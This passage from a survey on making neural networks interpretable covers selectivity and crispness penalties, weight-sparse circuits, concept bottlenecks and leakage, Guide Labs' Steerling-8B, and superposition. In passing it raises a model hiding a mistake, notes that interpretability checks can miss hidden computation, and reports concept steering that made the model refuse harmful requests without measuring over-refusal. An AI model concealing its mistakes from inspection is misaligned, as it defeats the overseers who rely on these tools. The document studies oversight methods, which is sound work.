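But Elhage and colleagues suspected that other features were passing through in weak activations. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and found that far more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after normalisation than before it. This was an informal check of one unit, and the person sorting knew which examples came from after normalisation. The researchers concluded that they had made some features easier to read and others harder. They warned that someone who looked only at the readable activations might believe they had understood everything.

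They later lost confidence in their readability score as well. It covered only each unit's strongest activations, so a design that makes those easier to interpret may leave the weaker ones as mixed as before. This is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because changing the units weakened the link between the score and what it was meant to measure.

The loss of ability in the experiment was obvious rather than hidden, and it disappeared once unreadable features could pass through again. This suggests those features were useful, although layer normalisation may also have helped by making training easier.

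### Rewarding units for responding to one class

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, had already tested a more direct kind of pressure on image classifiers. They measured how strongly each unit responded to one class of image, such as cats, compared with all the others:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and b is its average activation for the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers added the network's average selectivity to the training loss, multiplied by a number that could make training either discourage or encourage selectivity. They trained 20 networks at each value of that number.

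Less selective networks often did better. In one type of network, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy on new images from 51.57% to 53.60%. Reducing it further, to 0.12, returned accuracy to about its original level. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the mildest setting, and lowered it to about 25% at the strongest.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the less selective networks had kept the same selectivity in combinations of units, as in the earlier example in which a 45° rotation mixed two features without losing either. They searched for the most selective combinations they could find. These had become less selective too, so the penalty had not simply moved selectivity from single units into combinations.

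Raising selectivity probably hurts performance because it pushes each unit to represent a single class. A unit that detects fur helps to recognise cats, dogs and bears, so it scores poorly on selectivity for any one of them. Training that rewards selectivity discourages such shared features, although a person could easily understand them. Networks with softmax linear units were much less constrained, because each unit can stand for any feature and other features can pass through the normalisation step.

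The study covers only image classifiers, and its measure can give a low score to a unit that carries some information about many classes. The study is still good evidence that a poorly chosen readability target can badly damage a network. But the damage showed up in ordinary test accuracy, so anyone using these networks would have noticed it.

### A penalty that switched units off

Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, ran into a different problem in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*. Oskin's feed-forward layers use pairs of values, A and B, that always lie between 0 and 1. Each pair gives two outputs. A × B is high only when both are high, and A × (1 − B) is high when A is high and B is low. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. The attention layers use similar values.

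These values are easiest to read when they are close to 0 or 1, meaning "absent" or "present". Oskin therefore added a "crispness" penalty of v(1 − v) for each value v. The penalty is zero when v is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when v is 0.5.

A short derivation shows what went wrong. Let E be the average over many tokens, μ the average of v, and var the variance of v, which measures how much v changes from token to token.

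1. Multiplying out gives E[v(1 − v)] = E[v] − E[v²] = μ − E[v²].
2. By definition, var = E[v²] − μ², so E[v²] = μ² + var.
3. Substituting this into the first line gives E[v(1 − v)] = μ − μ² − var = μ(1 − μ) − var.

Some simple cases show what the formula rewards:

| How the value behaves | μ | μ(1 − μ) | var | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on a fifth of tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
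| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 on a fifth of tokens, 0.1 on the rest | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A value that is 1 on a fifth of tokens is a live detector because it carries information about the input. The penalty is also zero for a value that is always 0 or always 1, even though such a dead constant carries no information. Training can therefore remove the penalty on the blurred detector in the fourth row either by sharpening it or by fixing it at 0. The constant is often the easier solution because the penalty doesn't require the value to be useful. Once a value is very close to 0 or 1, further training barely changes it, so a dead unit usually stays dead.

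Oskin calls the penalty a variance-minimiser in disguise, which is slightly misleading because, if the average stays the same, a lower penalty means a higher variance. The formula shows only that the penalty does not favour units that respond to their input over units whose output is constant.

In practice, most of the feed-forward values died. Only 2% were "selective", Oskin's term for values that are usually close to 0 or 1 and still vary with the input. The penalty on feed-forward values also affected the attention layers, where the selective share fell from 27% to 20%. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 240, compared with 153 for the same model without the penalty.

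Oskin fixed this by adding a variance floor, a second penalty that applies when a value's variance falls below 0.003. The share of feed-forward values that were selective rose to 25%, and LAMBADA perplexity fell to 144. Oskin then made each unit a trainable blend of the logical operation and an ordinary non-linear step. In this final model, 78% of feed-forward values were selective, and the model performed about as well as a conventional transformer.

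Ordinary quality measures therefore detected the collapse, but they were less sensitive to a partial one. When Oskin applied the variance floor only to the attention layers, most of the lost quality returned even though just 8% of the feed-forward values were selective. Someone who checked only perplexity might have missed the partial collapse. A grammar test was a better indicator, because its scores rose only when both kinds of layer had the floor.

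The floor could be a problem for rare features. A perfect detector that is on for a share p of tokens has a variance of p(1 − p). If its feature appears in 1% of tokens, the variance is 0.0099, well above the floor. If the feature appears in 0.1% of tokens, the variance is about 0.001, which is below the floor, so the detector is penalized as if it were a dead constant. Training then pushes it to respond to more tokens than it should.

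The floor applies to A and B separately, not to their product, so a network could get around it by using the product to represent a rare feature. If A is on for 4% of tokens, B for 2.5%, and the two are independent, A × B is on for 0.1%. This works only for rare features that the network can build from two more common ones.

### What the readable model still contained

Selective values are easier to read than ordinary ones, but not all of them have clear names. Oskin tried to name the feed-forward units in the final model by looking at which words each one made more likely. This worked for 38.7% of them, and for 65.3% when Oskin also allowed for the different ways in which layers encode information.

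The readable design made individual units clearer, but the model still spread some abstract patterns over many units. One unit was enough to detect a new line, while a pattern that marked the boundaries of clauses and sentences used 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it.

One of Oskin's tests also shows that the amount of variation a description covers can be a poor measure of its quality. In each layer, a single pattern accounted for 74 to 90% of the variation in the outputs of the "A and B" units. But when Oskin removed these outputs in one of the deepest layers and put back only the main pattern, it restored just 3.7% of the lost performance, because most of the useful information was in many weaker patterns.

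Training did not make the final model's layers purely logical, though it never turned any unit into a purely ordinary one. Oskin estimates that the logical operations carried 87% of the important computation, which leaves some for the ordinary, less readable part of each blend. In related models, training became unstable once more than about half of a feed-forward layer was logical.

These units were useful for editing. Oskin changed individual units to make the model more likely to produce a chosen word, then measured how much the change affected predictions elsewhere. For the same intended effect, edits in the deeper half of the model changed predictions elsewhere 52 to 184 times less than similar edits to an ordinary transformer. The advantage was small in the earliest layers.

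### Penalising units that work together

Oskin also tried a decorrelation penalty, the average squared correlation between pairs of values, which discourages units from being active on the same tokens. Shared parts tend to raise this average. For example, a feature for royalty may help a network process texts about kings and texts about queens, so it is active alongside the more specific features for each.

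The penalty changed the network's internal organisation a great deal:

| Measure | No decorrelation penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Units that read each concept | 21 | 1.4 |
| Inputs needed to describe a unit | 2 | 15 |
| Selective feed-forward values | 78% | 62% |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 143 | 133 |

With the penalty, editing a single unit was enough to change one concept, where it had typically taken a group of 562, and the edit had much less effect on other predictions. Some predictions also became easier to explain. When the model continued "The cat is much bigger" with "than", about 15 components accounted for the prediction, compared with about 31 without the penalty and 1,200 in an ordinary transformer. Other predictions still depended on hundreds of components.

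This is the clearest case in Oskin's work of a possible hidden cost. The penalty replaced most of the shared parts with separate ones, while the quality scores stayed flat or improved slightly. But a network may need shared parts to combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* acknowledges that its quality tests use material similar to the training text, so they would not reveal such a loss. Oskin did not measure performance on new combinations, so the loss remains a reasonable but untested suspicion.

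All of these models had only 125 million parameters. Oskin trained each version once, so small differences between versions, such as the drop in perplexity from 143 to 133, could be due to chance. Many values have variances just above the threshold, so the selective share could also shift by tens of percentage points during training while the values hardly changed.

### Removing most of the connections

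In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) simplified the connections between units. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having few connections makes a unit easier to trace and makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many units.

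After each training step, the researchers kept the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and −0.05 and the rule keeps half of them, it becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can return if a later training step makes it large enough. Training began with all the weights in use, and the researchers usually reduced the number they kept over the first half of the run.

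They then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, and for each task they followed these steps:

1. They attached an on-off switch to every node, meaning each unit and each channel through which a layer reads or writes information.
2. They fixed every switched-off node at its average activation, so that it no longer responded to the input.
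3. They trained the switches to perform the task well with as few nodes as possible.
4. They took the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights in use) that predicted code about equally well. When Gao and colleagues switched off only a task's circuit, the model became much worse at that task.

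Some circuits were small enough to understand completely. One, with 12 nodes and nine connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string of text. An early unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, so the model produces the matching mark.

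Another circuit in the sparse model works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model produce too few closing brackets. They were right, and very long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

### What sparse connections cost

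In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider network with the same number of non-zero weights makes better predictions with smaller circuits. But the researchers could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because today's chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems.

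Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the team calls having to train a special model a downside they "put up with" because it makes the circuits so clean.

Sparsity could also do less visible harm by removing rarely used abilities, because the rule keeps large weights and a small weight may matter a great deal on a few inputs. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models had trouble with largely the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens agreed about as closely as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. If sparsity had removed a large and distinctive group of abilities, the agreement should have been weaker. But the comparison pools all tokens, so losing a rarely used ability would hardly affect the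 overall agreement.

Removing weights after training may not make a network simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on a transformer that classifies images. In one test, removing 70% of the model's weights increased the share of nodes used by its circuits by about one percentage point, from 19.8%. The OpenAI models could adapt to having few connections during training, which may explain the different result, although the tasks and methods also differed.

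### Whether the small circuits are complete

A circuit can perform a task even if other parts of the network also perform it. Drori (2026) replicated the main OpenAI results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the models' "true computations". Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. Fixing the other nodes at their average activations is a fairly lenient test, because it removes variation that could normally interfere with the circuit. Their circuits did much worse in early trials of a stricter test, which gave the other nodes activations from unrelated text.

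*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found signs of redundancy in another small model. It extracted 16 circuits of 20 units each, and 14 of them reproduced at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to the next word. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 of the 16 cases. In some of the others, much of the probability remained, so other parts of the model must have supported the same prediction. A safety check limited to the circuit would miss those parts.

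*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines single weights without choosing a task first. The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function describing where the weight mattered, and they tested this description on new text. One weight mattered at the words "import" and "from", which Python programs use to load other code.

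In the fairest comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same design and training text, descriptions held up reliably for 9.6% of the non-zero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The figure was 15% for one of the OpenAI models. Some language models wrote much better descriptions than others, so these percentages depend on which one was used, but the sparse models scored higher with all four that the researchers tried.

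Most of the non-zero weights still had no reliable description, partly because the Python functions used to describe them could examine only the tokens around a given position. These functions could not test whether a phrase refers to a person, so a weight with that role would count as unreadable even if a human could describe it in a few words.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could also train networks to have a larger share of readable weights. Such training would favour weights that respond to particular words or punctuation marks over weights that respond to meaning.

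### Readable circuits for ordinary models

Some of this effort may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the computations of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with their feed-forward units as with sparse autoencoders. If so, researchers can trace some circuits in a standard model without retraining it or fitting a dictionary. But a sparse description can still be hard to understand, since a few units that each respond to several things may be harder to interpret than many simple ones.

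Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In one test, they gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on the punctuation at the end of a line of code.

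As with a sparse autoencoder, the dense model stays unchanged, but the description of it may be incomplete.

The examples so far are very simple. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the forum post that announced the work (leogao, 2025), asked how the method could scale to larger circuits, such as those for the high-level goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. Gao and colleagues propose training bridged models on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception or refusal, but have tested their bridges only on short pieces of code.

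## Making predictions pass through a fixed list of concepts

When a network has clearer units and sparser connections, researchers still have to work out what each part stands for. With a concept bottleneck, developers first write a list of concepts, then build a layer that makes the network's prediction pass through them. This form of legibility training is the most like a land register, because someone fixes the categories in advance and the network has to fit them.

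### Concepts first, then an answer

Koh and colleagues gave the design its name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), although others had already used the idea for particular applications. The network works in two stages:

input x → concepts c → prediction y

In one test, the network identified bird species in photographs. The first stage scored each photo for concepts such as wing colour, and the second stage chose a species from those scores alone. In another, the network graded knee arthritis from X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs. Koh and colleagues found these networks about as accurate as ordinary ones. If the first stage misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct its score, and the second stage will recalculate the grade.

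Training requires a label for every concept in every example, which is expensive. In some later versions, a language model suggests the concepts, and CLIP, a network that compares images with text, scores how well each one fits an image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that labels produced this way are only as reliable as CLIP and may not reflect what an individual image contains.

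### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for building readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. In one example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests among criminal defendants about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula.

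Rudin also argues more generally that, for many problems, many different models fit the data about equally well, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one. Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work by Semenova and colleagues (2022) showing that these sets are large in practice. But the paper also lists Rudin among those who worry that readability necessarily reduces ability, which is nearly the opposite of Rudin's view.

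Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age. Photographs and text have no such columns, so a network has to construct its concepts first. Models in a Rashomon set can also behave differently on unusual inputs, because they only need to be equally accurate on average. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect little loss of average accuracy, but it does not rule out losses that the average doesn't show.

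### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose a network must distinguish gulls from terns, which are equally common in its photos, and its only concept is "has wings". Both birds have wings, so a second stage given only the correct answer to "has wings" could do no better than chance. But the first stage gives each photo a score between 0 and 1. If every gull gets 0.73 and every tern gets 0.71, the second stage can classify every photo correctly by answering "gull" above 0.72 and "tern" below it. Anyone reading the explanation would see only a fairly high score for "has wings".

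This is an example of leakage, which *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer y, measured in bits. The first term is the uncertainty left after learning only the yes-or-no concepts c, and the second is the uncertainty left after also learning the scores ĉ. In the example, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, so the leakage is one bit.

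Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If someone looks at a photo of a tern, sees the wings and raises the score from 0.71 to 1, the network will classify the bird as a gull.

Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found leakage in networks whose two stages are trained together. Joint training rewards the first stage for putting any information that helps the final prediction into its scores. Mahinpei and colleagues then reported, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), that leakage also occurs when the first stage is trained only to recognise the concepts and the second is trained afterwards.

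A test with handwritten digits shows that concept scores can carry more information than the concepts they are named for. The network has to decide whether a digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". If all ten digits are equally common, correct yes-or-no answers limit accuracy to 60%, because the network has to guess for every digit other than 4 and 5. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that networks of this kind still reach high accuracy. A score for "is a 4" also reflects how much an image resembles a 4, and a 9 usually resembles a 4 more than a 0 does. The second stage can therefore learn to use the two scores to tell odd from even among the other digits too. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with random concepts, and it grew as they added more of them.

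### Ways to stop leakage, and what they cost

Developers can round every score to 0 or 1. The gulls and terns then look identical, so the leakage stops and accuracy falls to 50%. Rounding also removes information about uncertainty, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses another remedy, training the second stage on the correct concept labels. The second stage receives the first stage's scores only after training, so it never learns to associate a score of 0.73 with gulls.

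Both remedies preserve the meaning of the concept names by withholding information the network could have used. Little is lost if the list of concepts is complete, but accuracy may fall if it isn't. In that case, the leakage was a sign that the list had left out something useful.

A third option is to add a side channel, an unnamed part of the layer that carries whatever the named concepts miss. Concept bottleneck generative models (2024) have such a channel and a penalty that encourages it to hold different information from the named concepts. This gives the leftover information a planned place in the network, which Brasília's plan never gave to the settlements around the city. But people inspecting the network still do not know what the channel contains. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats side channels as another route for leakage, since they can carry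 information about both the concepts and the answer.

Measuring leakage in a large network is difficult. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests its measure mainly on artificial data and leaves real-world datasets to future work.

### A library of 33,000 concepts

The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to a language model with eight billion parameters. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release post, describes the model as the first that can trace any word it produces to the prompt, to readable concepts and to training data.

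No suitable list of concepts existed for a model of this size, so the company built one:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages and gave each one tags, such as "fishing-techniques". This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. The researchers sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning and threw out about 17,000 groups whose tags did not fit together well.
3. A language model named each remaining group, and the researchers merged near-duplicates, leaving more than 33,000 concepts.
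4. They trained a smaller model to mark which concepts appear in each passage of the training text.

The names seem reasonably good. For 34 of the concepts, people saw the words most strongly associated with each concept and rated several possible names without knowing where the names came from. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This tests whether the names fit the words in the training text, not whether the finished network uses the concepts as their names suggest.

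The library leaves out groups of tags that did not look coherent, because they never received a name. It also consists mostly of topics. Of 33,732 labels, about 80 describe tone, 38 concern references to demographic groups and eight are "alignment-relevant". Some of the topics, such as weapons, must also matter for safety. But a list of topics may be poorly suited to describing how a model goes about a task, for instance whether it is hiding a mistake.

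### Named, unnamed and left over

Steerling's concept layer sits just before the step that turns the network's internal state into word predictions. It splits that state, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + e

- **k** is the named part. Each of the 33,732 labels has its own direction, and k adds up these directions in proportion to how active each concept is.
- **u** is built in the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the network learns for itself.
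- **e** is whatever is left over.

The last step only multiplies and adds, so the score of every candidate word splits exactly into a named, an unnamed and a leftover contribution. But the split does not force information through the named part. The three parts always add up to the original state, so in ordinary use the prediction is the same as without the split.

Training uses four losses. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden words anywhere in a passage. The main loss measures how well it does this.

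The concept loss rewards the network for recognising the labelled concepts. The labels show only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, so the loss uses the chance that at least one word expresses it. If each of three words has an activation of 0.2, that chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49.

The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to match whatever the correct named concepts do not account for, which keeps the leftover small. Finally, the independence loss penalises the named and unnamed parts for varying together.

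The independence loss detects only linear relationships. Suppose a named quantity is equally often −1, 0 and 1, and an unnamed quantity is its square. Their covariance is zero, although the first determines the second. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that its accounting needs only this kind of independence, because the last step is linear. That is a fair defence of the accounting, but the named part could still carry information that its names do not cover.

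The main protection against leakage is teacher forcing. For part of the training, the researchers replaced the network's own named part with one calculated from the correct labels, so the network could not pass extra information through it. They did this all the time at first, reduced it to half the time during the main training run and stopped during a shorter final run.

In an experiment on a smaller version with about 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the words the concept makes more likely. When they kept teacher forcing at half, the rating climbed to about 3.7. When they reduced teacher forcing to zero early on, the rating stayed near 2.6. The names were much less accurate, but the loss and benchmark scores hardly changed, so ordinary measures of performance did not reveal the problem. Steerling-8B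 scored 3.77 after the final run, so removing teacher forcing late did not cause the same decline.

### What the scaling results can support

Guide Labs' main claim is that making a model readable reduces its performance by a small, fixed amount that does not grow with the model's size. To test this, Guide Labs trained both diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right language models at many sizes, with and without the concept layer, then fitted curves relating loss to computing power.

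| Model type | Rate at which the loss falls | Estimated lowest possible loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

A more negative rate means the loss falls faster as computing power increases. On these figures, the concept layer harms performance less at larger scales. The researchers attribute this partly to the fixed size of the library. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest networks but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so it harms the performance of the smallest networks most.

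The intervals are far too wide to support the last column's literal implication that very large models would do better with the concept layer than without it. They are also too wide to show that the performance loss from the layer stays small at much larger scales. The networks without the concept layer used at most 10²⁰ calculations, while Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²². The paper reports no comparable model without the layer at that size, so its results don't directly show the performance loss there.

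The curves did predict Steerling's own loss quite well, even though they came from networks that used less than a two-hundredth of the computing power. The loss was 2.72, against a prediction of 2.61, which means that Steerling gave the correct words roughly 10% less probability than expected. The loss of a model with a concept layer is therefore fairly predictable, but this result doesn't show how much the layer adds to it.

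Benchmarks give a rougher comparison. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests, about 10% below the average of six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It beat two of them and trailed the best, OLMo 2 7B, by almost 16 percentage points. After instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, about a quarter below the average of five similar models. The models also differ in training data and methods, so the gaps could come from many things besides the concept layer.

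Average loss can also miss serious problems. In the second half of Steerling's main training run, the loss stayed roughly level while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The researchers traced the drop to hiding too many words at once and fixed it in the final run. The concept library did not cause the drop, but a gap in the library that affected only a few kinds of text could go unnoticed in the same way.

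### How much passes through names

Guide Labs measures "concept contribution", the share of each word's score that comes from the concept layer, and reports 0.876 for Steerling-8B. The calculation ignores plus and minus signs and adds the named and unnamed contributions together:

concept contribution = (named + unnamed) / (named + unnamed + leftover)

Two very different models can therefore get the same result:

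| | Named | Unnamed | Leftover | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly readable | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Mostly unreadable | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.89 |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does not give the named share separately. The only estimate comes from an informal test in *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026), which ran the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Named concepts supplied between 7% and 18% of the combined named and unnamed contribution to each token. The strongest named concept for "popular" sensibly covered words such as "popular" and "famous", while the strongest for "Python" concerned data types in computer code. One sentence is not enough to establish an average, but if the result is typical, most of the concept layer's contribution has no name from the library.

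Some of the unnamed concepts can be named afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) looked at which words each one makes more likely and found concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These examples suggest that a library of topics leaves out the spelling and grammar that predicting a word also depends on. The unnamed concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 for coherence, and the named ones between 0.35 and 0.45. Labelling the unnamed concepts this way is similar to labelling the entries of a sparse autoencoder, and in both cases a convincing name may be wrong.

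*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the design that had no leftover part and reported that it performed almost as well as ordinary models. In a later test on the 1.5-billion-parameter version, however, training without the leftover part raised concept contribution to 1 by definition, but the loss was higher throughout, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guide Labs therefore kept the leftover part.

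This is the clearest measured drawback of forcing predictions through the concept layer. It arose even though the network could still use its unnamed concepts, and it was plainly visible in ordinary tests. Removing the leftover part from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so that part may matter more during training than afterwards.

### Rare concepts and harmful requests

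Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B detects its named concepts in new text with an AUROC of 0.962. This is a good score, but it covers only concepts already in the library.

The researchers also tested whether they could push the model's writing towards a named concept by adding that concept's direction to the internal state. After the main training run, less common concepts often failed to respond, and roughly a third never became active however strong the push. The researchers think this happened because the model had never encountered such pushes in training. They included some in the final run, and the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. They did not report separate results for less common concepts, so the problem may remain for some of them.

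The most direct safety evidence comes from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). The company gave Steerling-8B requests for harmful content, including help with weapons and self-harm. Without intervention, the base model gave harmful answers to 80% of them. The company then suppressed concepts linked to harmful answers and copied in the pattern of concept activity that goes with "I cannot help with that". The rate fell to 29%, a better result than training a different model on 10,000 corrected examples.

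The experiment shows that developers can use the concept layer to control a model's behaviour, but it does not test whether the named concepts contain all the information needed to recognise a harmful request. The reconstructions of sparse autoencoders lacked some of that information. Guide Labs also did not report how often the same intervention made the model refuse harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would have reduced the harmful rate to zero.

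## What hard-to-read structure does for a network

Concept layers, selective units and sparse connections all limit structure that people find hard to read. Losing that structure matters only if it was useful. Superposition may improve a network's predictions at a given size, duplicated parts can compensate when one fails, and rarely used connections may handle unusual inputs. Researchers have studied each of these possible benefits in ordinary networks, usually for reasons unrelated to readability, and in some of their results the tidier network did better.

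### Superposition and model width

The loss of language models falls predictably as the models get larger. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition explains much of this. They used a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues, in which a network stores n features in m units. Some features are much more common than others, as some words are in a language. They could make the network use more or less superposition by changing how training treats the size of the weights.

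With little superposition, the network stored the most common features and dropped the rest. If it stores exactly one feature per unit, the loss is

loss = 4/3 × (pₘ₊₁ + … + pₙ)

Each p is how often a dropped feature appears, with features ranked from most to least common. The 4/3 is the average squared strength of a feature when it is present. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and its loss came from interference. When many directions share m units, the squared overlap between two typical directions is about 1/m, so doubling the units roughly halves the loss.

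Suppose a network stores one feature per unit, and there are 50,000 features to store. The second most common feature appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, roughly as word frequencies do. A network with 4,000 units would have to drop 46,000 features, and even if these were the rarest, they would make up about 22% of all feature occurrences. Doubling the width to 8,000 units would reduce this share only to 16%, and halving the original 22% would take about 14,000 units. Storing all 50,000 features would take 12.5 times the original width. Because the number of weights in a transformer grows roughly with the square of its width, the network would need about 156 times as many weights at the same depth.

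A developer would easily notice a loss of that size, but not the loss of the 30,000th feature alone, which accounts for about three in every million occurrences.

Liu and colleagues also examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on width m fell as m^−0.91, close to the m^−1 that the toy model predicts. But they treated each token as a feature and examined only the final step, which turns activations into word predictions. Shi and colleagues point out that this leaves the intermediate layers unmeasured. The theory plausibly explains why width helps, but it does not measure what a readable language model would lose.

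Liu and colleagues suggest that developers should encourage superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. Training for legibility usually discourages superposition, but it need not reduce accuracy if the network can be wider. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split units into several sparser ones without adding nonzero weights. The units became less mixed, and accuracy rose on logic tasks and image classification. Splitting the units at random worked nearly as well. Like weight-sparse transformers, though, wide networks with few connections can run inefficiently on today's chips.

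### Superposition as a weakness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail, such as a photo with faint added noise. Superposition could make such attacks easier. In the two-unit colour network, the full amount of red gives activations of (1, 0). If an attacker adds 0.3 each of green and blue, the activations become (0.7, 0), which the network reads back as 0.7 of red and no green or blue. With one unit per colour, red would stay at 1 and the added green and blue would be visible.

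In a larger network, an attacker can spread the change over many features. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, adding 0.1 of each shifts the target by 0.5. Ordinary inputs rarely contain such a combination, so the weakness hardly affects average performance.

Elhage and colleagues found that when superposition formed in their toy networks, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested the link in small classifiers. According to Shi and colleagues, once these networks had as many units as classes, their feature directions stopped overlapping and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The 2025 paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for this weakness, but does not show that it is necessary. Preventing the attacks also required extra width, so this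 result doesn't show that a network of fixed size would be better off storing fewer features.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further, arguing that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples in general. Part of its evidence comes from ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust versions of the model, which could mean that those versions used less superposition. Shi and colleagues note that other differences between the models might also explain the result.

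Training a network to resist attacks can make it lose features, along with whatever those features did. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), toy networks trained this way dropped more features than ordinary ones, at least when features were moderately sparse.

Less mixed features can also protect against bad training data. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) compared ordinary image features with less mixed ones by training simple classifiers on them, after corrupting some of the labels. The less mixed features came either from a sparse autoencoder or from a training method that discourages mixing from the start:

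| Image collection and features | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with 90% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet-100, sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 45.9% |
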